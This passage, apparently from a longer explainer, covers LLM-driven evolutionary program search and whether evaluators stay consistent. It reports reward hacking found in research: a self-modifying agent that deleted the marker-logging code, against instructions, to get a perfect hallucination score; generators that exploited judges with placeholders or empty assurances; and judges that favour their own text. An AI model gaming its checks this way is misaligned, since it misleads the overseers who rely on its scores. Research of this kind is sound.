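Researchers have built search systems for some mathematical and engineering problems where a program can run a candidate solution and score it, which the shop can't do for its product descriptions. A language model reads a few stored programs and writes a new one. A computer runs and scores the new program, which can then appear in later prompts. The model's weights stay fixed, so any progress within a run comes from conditioning on the archive.

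### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a scoring program and a starting program with one function to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. Software picks two programs from the archive, favouring high scores.
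2. It puts them into a prompt as versions 0 and 1 of the function, with the better one second, followed by an empty version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. An evaluator runs the new program. If the program takes too long or gives an invalid result, the software discards it. Otherwise it stores the program with its score.

One test of FunSearch was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with three positions per dimension such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch evolved a function that ranks the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of missing it.

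FunSearch also improved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. With 100,000 items, the new rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the standard rule it started from. Every run on this problem produced a rule that beat the standard one.

An archive lets a search accumulate improvements one at a time. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, each of which raises the score, and the model finds the next one in 1% of its attempts. If the archive stores every improvement, the search takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Without an archive, a single attempt would have to include all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ if they are independent.

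This advantage depends on a score that rewards partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude mathematical proofs because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended FunSearch's method from single functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. Its prompts include earlier programs with their scores and test results, and the model usually proposes edits instead of rewriting everything. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. To save computing time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop programs that do badly.

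AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for multiplication procedures, through 15 successive changes, rather than by writing the procedure directly. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems chosen by the researchers, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes later work, including new results on how hard it is to solve certain optimisation problems even approximately.

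Several groups have since built open-source systems. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe a system that needed only about 150 programs to beat AlphaEvolve's solution to the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The system also beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, on six of nine with matched settings and budgets. This second comparison is more informative because the published AlphaEvolve results may have used a different amount of computing.

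EvoX (2026) also changes its search strategy during a run. It is hard to say which successor is strongest. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two systems can search equally well but get different scores because one happens to write programs with more adjustable numbers. The paper also cites research in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

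### What a computed score does and doesn't protect

A computed score can't drift toward the outputs as an editor's taste can, because a program that counts points gets the same total however many similar solutions it has checked. The score also isn't affected by a model's bias toward its own style. If the scoring program is correct, mistakes that would fool a reader can't enter the archive as successes.

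Novikov and colleagues also allow a language model to grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity. This makes the loop depend on a model's preferences again, which risks bias.

A scoring program can filter out only the flaws it measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their scoring programs to guide the system toward valid solutions. The loop therefore needed human judgement, even though no person approved individual programs.

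A score can also reward solutions that work only on the test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that four systems had written for programming contests and rescored them on private tests the systems hadn't used. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public scores rose without a matching gain on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's solution gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. The analysis covered only 30 combinations of run and problem, so it is weak evidence about which system overfits more in general.

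An ordinary score does not preserve variety either, because it ranks solutions so finely that repeated selection leaves very little. This is a problem for a search because a design that looks weak now may lead to the best solution later.

### Separate populations and resets

FunSearch divides its archive into separate populations, called islands, which all begin with the user's starting program. Each prompt uses programs from one island, and the new program joins that island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

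A successful design can't spread to other islands between resets, but the resets themselves reduce variety. Suppose there are ten islands and scores are so noisy that each reset removes five at random. After one reset, two randomly chosen islands have a 16% chance of descending from the same original island. After ten resets, that chance rises to about 82%. With more frequent resets, the search spends less time on weak designs, but separate designs have less time to develop.

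FunSearch also maintains variety within an island. It groups programs that have the same scores on all test inputs, so a hundred programs that perform identically count as one group. The software picks group $i$, with average score $s_i$, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{s_i/T}, \qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of programs in the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are fixed settings. At first the software often picks weaker groups. As programs accumulate, $T$ falls and the choice narrows to the best groups, until $n$ reaches a multiple of $N$ and $T$ returns to $T_0$. Within the chosen group, the software favours shorter programs.

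ShinkaEvolve also uses islands, but lets programs occasionally move between them. Each island's best program must stay where it is, so that no single program takes over every island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite supplementary tests as evidence that each part of FunSearch matters. Lange and colleagues tested other parts of ShinkaEvolve separately, but not the islands.

### The best program in each category

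MAP-Elites is an older evolutionary method that sorts solutions into categories and keeps the best one in each. A new program enters an empty category regardless of its score, but it replaces an existing program only if it scores higher.

Suppose a search for circle packings has produced eight programs with four designs:

| Program | Design | Score | Among the top four? | Best of its design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
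| A | Spiral | 92 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Spiral | 91 | Yes | No |
| C | Spiral | 90 | Yes | No |
| D | Spiral | 89 | Yes | No |
| E | Grid | 84 | No | Yes |
| F | Rings | 80 | No | Yes |
| G | Grid | 78 | No | No |
| H | Random | 71 | No | Yes |

Keeping the top four programs leaves only spirals, with an average score of 90.5. Keeping the best program of each design leaves A, E, F and H, which average about 82 and include the same best program. If spirals can't score above 93 but a few changes would raise the ring design to 96, the second archive still has a ring program to build on, while with the first the model would have to invent the design again.

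Selection in MAP-Elites still reduces each category to one program, but it can't remove a category. The result therefore depends heavily on how the operator defines the categories. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of measures AlphaEvolve can use. If the categories in the table were four ranges of length, four spiral programs of different lengths could fill the archive, and it would look varied even though it contained only one design.

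AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands, so its results don't show how much either contributes.

### Rarely used parents and near-duplicates

A varied archive helps only if the software uses it. ShinkaEvolve therefore favours parents that score well but have produced few new programs so far. One of its rules picks program $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+N_i},$$

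where $F_i$ is the program's score, $m$ is the median score in the island, $N_i$ is the number of its offspring, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly scores matter. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for a strong program with eight offspring and 0.5 for an average one with none. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the software is five times as likely to pick the average program.

Over many rounds, this rule strongly limits the advantage of high scores. If the set of programs and their score factors stayed fixed, each program's number of offspring would grow at a rate proportional to its score factor divided by $1+N_i$, and would eventually become proportional to the square root of its score factor. A program with four times the score factor of another would end up with only twice as many offspring.

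Lange and colleagues compared this rule on circle packing with two alternatives. Always modifying the best program worked well at first but soon stopped producing improvements. Always modifying the original program, which amounts to searching without an archive, did worst.

ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicates before running them. It computes an embedding of each new program's code and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs in the island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and ShinkaEvolve discards it if not. On circle packing, rejecting programs by similarity alone clearly improved the search over accepting every proposal. Adding the language model's judgement helped only slightly.

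Code similarity is an imperfect measure of variety. Two programs can look different but use the same method, and changing one number can greatly improve a program's score while leaving its text almost the same. A strict similarity filter might therefore reject a useful adjustment.

Even with these devices, when Lange and colleagues started ShinkaEvolve from strong solutions to ten contest problems, it improved them by about 2.3% on average but often stayed close to the original method. They suggest that it may overfit to the initial solution.

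### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same approach can improve the agent that writes the code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats this cycle:

1. Software picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
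2. The agent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
4. If it works and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. The underlying language model doesn't change, so improvements come from better tools and procedures. For example, one agent gained a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.

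After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the top scorer on so few tasks may explain part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with three simpler versions:

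| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak test of whether variety helps. It had to build on the latest working agent even after a harmful change, and a single backup of the best agent would have solved that problem. The version that always modified the best agent avoided the problem, so its gap of 8 to 10 percentage points is better evidence for using a varied archive.

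The full system's best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that always built on the best agent would have abandoned both. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Its lead over the simpler versions therefore seems larger than ordinary variation between runs, although Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for those versions.

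Tests in new settings gave mixed results. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so it hadn't merely adapted to SWE-bench. With other language models, the best agent from the Polyglot run beat the original by just over one point, scoring 33.3% versus 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% versus 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but such small gains are weak support.

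### An agent that gamed its score

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce how often the language model wrote text that looked like a tool's output when it hadn't run any tool. To detect this, they had the software add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted it as a fake tool run.

One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the scoring program could no longer detect the problem, which remained. Another agent scored 1.67 and had reduced the problem without gaming the score.

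The scoring rule would have favoured the cheating agent as a parent because it had the higher score, and its offspring could then have inherited the change. An archive makes such a change easier to trace because it records each agent's ancestors and edits, but someone still has to check those records. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code that checked for the fault, though the agent that removed the markers did so while that code was hidden.

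The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and storing agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), this is meant to approximate the original Gödel machine more closely. Judging descendants could help a search keep an agent that scores poorly but has descendants that score well, though any flaw in the underlying score would still affect the search.

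### Repetition in 2026 experiments

A search can lose variety even if it accepts every valid change. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so no score could favour one design. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, and the researchers recorded each program's structure separately from details such as "left" or "right".

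In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, so these runs added fewer than 21 new structures in 300 steps. Many alternated between a few programs or returned to the same one. The rate varied with the prompt and the model, but the pattern persisted across the tested conditions.

The researchers also tested a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code. It showed no comparable convergence, so the small programming language alone can't explain the result. But each request to the language model included only the current program. A model also given an archive of earlier programs might repeat itself less.

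Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four complete search systems with archives and scores: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA. Each run had 100 rounds. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the runs, and the pattern appeared in all four systems and with all five language models. The devices for maintaining variety therefore didn't prevent repetition.

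Restoring a deleted line can be useful if deleting it was a mistake, so the 30% isn't all wasted effort. Pelleriti and colleagues also found no change in this kind of repetition after major improvements. But other results suggest much of the search was unproductive. The best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final solution.

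The models also adjusted numbers in the programs more often than they made any other type of edit, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise the score. To see how much the later rounds added, the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run.

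The earlier search was still needed, since it had produced the designs that the researchers tuned. But the result suggests that such problems are better handled by having the language model look for new designs and an ordinary optimiser adjust the numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues also propose showing the model which lines earlier rounds deleted, or filtering out proposals that restore them, but they haven't tested either.

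## Measurements of whether evaluators stay consistent

Unlike a fixed scoring program, an editor or a language-model judge may score the same output differently in a later round. Suppose the average score of the shop's descriptions rises from 6 to 8 in a year. There are four possible causes, and several can apply at once:

- The descriptions are better.
- The descriptions have come to fit the evaluator's weaknesses. For example, they may be longer, and the evaluator may overrate length.
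- The evaluator has changed, perhaps because the supplier of the judge model has updated it.
- A person has revised the criteria.

### Scoring old and new outputs with both evaluators

If the shop has kept its old descriptions and its old judge model, it can have each judge score both sets:

| | Old descriptions | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| New evaluator | 6.8 | 8.0 |

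The shop's records show only the rise from 6.0 to 8.0. One point of that rise appears under the old evaluator too, which scores the new descriptions at 7.0. The other point comes from changing the evaluator, since the new one scores the same descriptions at 8.0.

The new evaluator gives both sets of descriptions higher scores than the old one did, but the increase is larger for the new descriptions, so the measured improvement is 1.2 points rather than 1.0. The extra 0.2 could mean that the generator and evaluator have adapted to each other, that the new evaluator distinguishes good descriptions better, or it could be chance. If this difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across products, a test with 100 products has a standard error of 0.15. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 900 products.

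Even the point gained under the old evaluator may not be a real improvement. If that evaluator selected what entered the archive, the generator has been conditioning for a year on whatever the evaluator overrates. A frozen evaluator keeps making the same errors, so the outputs can shift steadily towards what it scores too highly.

Selection inflates scores even if the generator learns nothing. Suppose each score is the sum of a draft's quality and the evaluator's error. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. If the evaluator picks the best of four drafts, the winner's score is on average 1.46 points above the mean, but its quality is only 0.73 above. A second evaluator whose errors were unrelated to the first's would score the winner 0.73 above the mean on average. If the two evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second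 would score it 1.09 above.

### Outputs that fit the evaluator's weaknesses

Much of the evidence on whether evaluators stay consistent comes from reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its preferences, then optimised a generator against a proxy and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

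The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the generator kept improving by the proxy's standard. This is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. If the formula holds that far, an operator who goes about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point loses the whole gain, with a proxy score that looks better than ever.

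In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate this pattern.

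More preference data makes a proxy more accurate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) therefore includes the amount of data in its formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

An operator can also collect new preferences on the latest outputs and retrain the evaluator. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds with a small generator and a gold model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the generator had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances with every method they tested for combining preference data across rounds.

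The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restarting the generator from its original weights. Generators that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

This is an argument against the shop freezing the evaluator that runs the acceptance step, because an evaluator that isn't updated on the latest outputs can't learn to recognise their faults. The shop can update that evaluator and keep a separate frozen one for measurement, as Wolf and colleagues did with their gold model.

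Some failures are much cruder than a gradual decline. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model generated research ideas, and a judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to almost 1.0 by the eleventh. The generator produced placeholders such as "your answer here", and the judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave it full marks. The researchers found this by reading outputs with perfect scores.

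Over-optimisation can also reduce variety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 when its training reward came from a judge with a list of criteria. Another method, which used a training curriculum and comparisons between outputs, lowered it to 7.52. That method changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

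Evaluators that run code have weaknesses too. An early version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that repeatedly optimise programs against a quick test. In 73.8% of runs on GPU code and 46.8% on algorithmic problems, the test score improved but performance on the real task did not.

### Judges that prefer their own text

When one model both writes and judges, its errors as a judge may favour its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with summaries that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people had written of 2,000 news articles. Each model chose between its own summary and another without being told who had written them.

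All three models favoured their own summaries. The argument doesn't rely on human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, while GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 50% of the time. These add up to 120%. If both models judged by the same standard, the figures would add up to 100%, so the extra 20 points must come from a difference between the judges.

However, that difference need not be favouritism, because a model may write the kind of summary it rates highly without recognising the text as its own. To test whether recognition matters, Panickssery and colleagues measured how well models could identify their own summaries. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise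 them.

A test with swapped labels gave mixed support for this explanation. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. The swap had no clear effect on either model in the other collection, or on Llama 2 in either collection. The order of the summaries also had a strong influence. When the researchers reversed it, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Averaging over both orders removes this order bias from the comparison, but an acceptance step that compares the summaries in only one order would keep it.

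Comparisons that don't control for quality can't distinguish self-preference from a correct judgement that the model's own output is better. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, had six models and fifty people score one another's answers. They concluded that models overrate their own answers and undervalue human ones, but they had no independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a reference judgement from the score a model gives its own output.

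In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers, and looked at cases where only one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of their eleven judges, preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were generally worse at recognising the ones they made.

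Even this doesn't prove that the judge favours an answer because the judge wrote it. A model that gets a problem wrong probably also judges answers to that problem badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favoured its own answer than the substitute.

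Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own worse answer with an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20 percentage points above the control. The maths result is based on only 20 problems.

The effect reversed for the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This casts doubt on the original explanation, but GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the control didn't match the summaries by how inferior they were. If GPT-4's inferior summaries were worse than the other models', that alone could make the effect negative.

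Averages can also hide self-preference in particular models. On the maths problems, the average effect almost disappeared, but it combined positive surpluses for some models with negative ones for others. Roytburg and colleagues found a clear surplus in several larger models.

For an operator, the reason a judge accepts its own wrong answers affects the choice of remedy more than the amount of damage. If it accepts them 86% of the time, most of these errors enter the archive whether the judge recognises its own text or can't solve the problem. Paraphrasing or a different judge may help in the first case, but in the second the operator needs to supply the correct answer or use a more capable judge. Retrieval experiments in which a model over-cites its own articles leave the same question about the cause open.

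Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is another possible remedy. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control, the benefit was inconsistent and self-preference increased in some models.

### A judge that changes with its context

An evaluator can change even if its weights and instructions stay the same. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 university application essays. One copy of the model gave feedback and scores out of ten, another rewrote the essay, and they repeated this five times. The two copies could see one or three earlier rounds.

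Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities also graded the essays. Each essay had three graders, and no grader saw two versions from the same series. Another copy of the model, called the offline judge, scored each version without seeing the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the conversation scored the rewritten essays much higher than people did. Human scores had fallen by the last version, and people saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising by the end.

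Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the writer and judge exploit the same shortcuts. But the offline judge was the same model reading the same essays, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays alone didn't cause the inflation. The conversation had changed how the model scored them, so the inflation came at least partly from a change in the evaluator.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, although each setting had only 23 series. A judge that is given its own earlier scores and feedback may apply a different standard from one that isn't, so the simplest precaution for an acceptance step is to start every judgement with an empty conversation.

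### Judges that train with the generator

Some systems change the evaluator on purpose. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, based on Llama 2 70B, as both generator and judge. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of evaluation that agreed with human rankings. Each self-rewarding round then had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt.
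2. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the software averaged the scores.
3. The researchers trained it with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

The retrained model was also the judge in the next round:

| | Before self-rewarding | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
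| Answers scored 5 that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answer length compared with the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The judge didn't deteriorate in these two rounds and may have improved slightly, but most of its ability came from the human data. A version without the evaluation examples agreed with 65.1% of the human rankings. Adding those examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and self-rewarding raised it by another 3.0.

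The growing length makes the win rate harder to interpret, since GPT-4 may favour longer answers too. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. This is evidence of a real improvement, but they may also favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and don't know whether reward hacking would appear with more rounds.

Measuring a judge's agreement with rankings can't show whether the judge has become more lenient. If the judge adds half a point to every score, the ranking stays the same. This wouldn't affect Yuan and colleagues' training, which uses only the order of the answers. But a system that accepts every output scoring above 4.5 could start accepting much weaker ones.

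*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) documents a shift of this kind. The method adds a third role for the model, the meta-judge, which compares the judge's evaluations to produce training data for the judge. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the meta-judge is meant to keep a stagnant judge from limiting progress and causing reward hacking. After one round, however, the meta-judge almost always preferred the evaluation with the higher score. On a fixed set of prompts, the mean score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds.

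*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, which strengthens answers the model already gives high probability. If a question has two possible answers, each round of the many-drafts update for repeated selection squares their probabilities and rescales them. After three rounds, a right answer that starts at 60% reaches 96%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 4%. The loop improves accuracy when the model is already right more often than wrong, but otherwise it makes the model more confident in its errors.

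Rentschler and Roberts (2026) directly compared changing and frozen evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The evaluator was either the model itself, which changed during training, or a frozen copy of the original model.

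When the model judged its own solutions, its accuracy against the answer key rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the answer key supplied the reward. The higher scores in this period therefore reflected better solutions.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions contained empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. Freezing the judge doesn't prevent this, since accuracy also peaked and then fell with two other frozen judges.

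### People who revise their criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for a model's outputs and turn them into automatic checks. Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria also depended on the particular outputs users had seen.

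Evaluators often revise their criteria because they have learned something from the outputs. The shop's editor might start with three rules: be accurate, name the material and stay under 80 words. After reading fifty descriptions, the editor notices that most end with a question such as "Ready to upgrade your kitchen?" and starts rejecting them. This rule would have been hard to think of in advance, and forbidding the editor to add it would keep the scores comparable but leave the shop with a worse standard.

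But revising the criteria also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If the new rule lowers the average score from 7.5 to 6.5, the assistant seems to have got worse, though it hasn't changed. The revised criteria can also be unfair to the first assistant if the shop tests a second one, because they cover the first assistant's faults in detail and may miss the second's entirely.

The editor can rescore the old descriptions under the current rules and compare them with the new ones. But the editor can't score the new descriptions as they would have last year, so the crossed comparison is missing those scores. If the shop keeps dated versions of its written criteria, someone else can estimate the missing scores by applying the old version.

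A changed score also doesn't show whether the editor has learned something or just got used to the assistant's style, as in the model of co-evolving preferences. One possible test is to have the editor write down the new rule and give it to someone who has never read the assistant's work. If that person reaches similar verdicts by applying it, the rule is clear enough for someone else to use and familiarity is a less likely explanation, though the rule could still be wrong.

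### Frozen test items and blind regrading

The easiest way to detect a change in an evaluator is to have it score the same fixed set of test items again. The operator should compare average scores as well as rankings, because an evaluator can become more lenient without changing the order of the items. This test can miss changes that affect only kinds of output not included in the set. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that a judge can keep its agreement with a benchmark while its preferences shift on other kinds of output.

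Knowing an output's history can influence a human evaluator's score, which is a reason to hide whether a description is old or new. Pan and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their graders didn't know which version they were reading, and their scores revealed a decline that the judge in the conversation had missed. But no one graded the same essay again months later, so the study provides little evidence of how well regrading detects changes in a person's standard.

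A shop that regrades old descriptions to check whether an editor's standard has changed has to include rejected descriptions as well as approved ones. Suppose the editor's standard is constant, but borderline descriptions pass only half the time. If the shop regrades only the borderline ones that passed, about half will now fail, and the editor will seem to have become stricter. In a random sample of all old submissions, chance would produce about as many changes from "reject" to "approve" as from "approve" to "reject".

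A small sample will often be inconclusive. Suppose the editor regrades 100 descriptions and changes 20 verdicts, 14 towards approval and 6 towards rejection. If the editor's standard had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. With 200 descriptions and twice as many changes in each direction, 28 and 12, the probability would be about 2%.

### Independent evaluators and outcome checks

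Frozen items and regrading cannot show that the original standard was sound. To check the standard, the operator needs an evaluator with different weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model in training raised the score it got from a small Qwen judge by writing overlong replies, asking needless questions and repeating earlier lines. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in the training.

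Adding more judges to the acceptance step is less reliable. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, including the one being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Different models can make the same errors, and a judge that supplies the reward is no longer an independent check on the result.

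Human evaluators can also be misled. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes research in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so people accepted their wrong answers more often.

Developers can also find and correct an evaluator's weaknesses during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model regularly examine new outputs and write penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge then applied the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on external benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. But each new penalty changes the evaluator, so the total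 reward can't be used to track progress, and external benchmarks are still needed.

Checking even a small share of outcomes gave the clearest protection in these experiments. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the right answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable in long runs that collapsed without those answers. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting. The test covered one model and problems with short numerical answers, so 1% may not be enough in other settings.

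The shop could check whether customers return fewer products, which doesn't depend on the editor's taste. Because prices, seasons and product quality also affect returns, the shop would have to show old and new descriptions to customers at random during the same period. It would need about 6,700 orders for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 5% to 4%.

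## What has been observed in deployed systems

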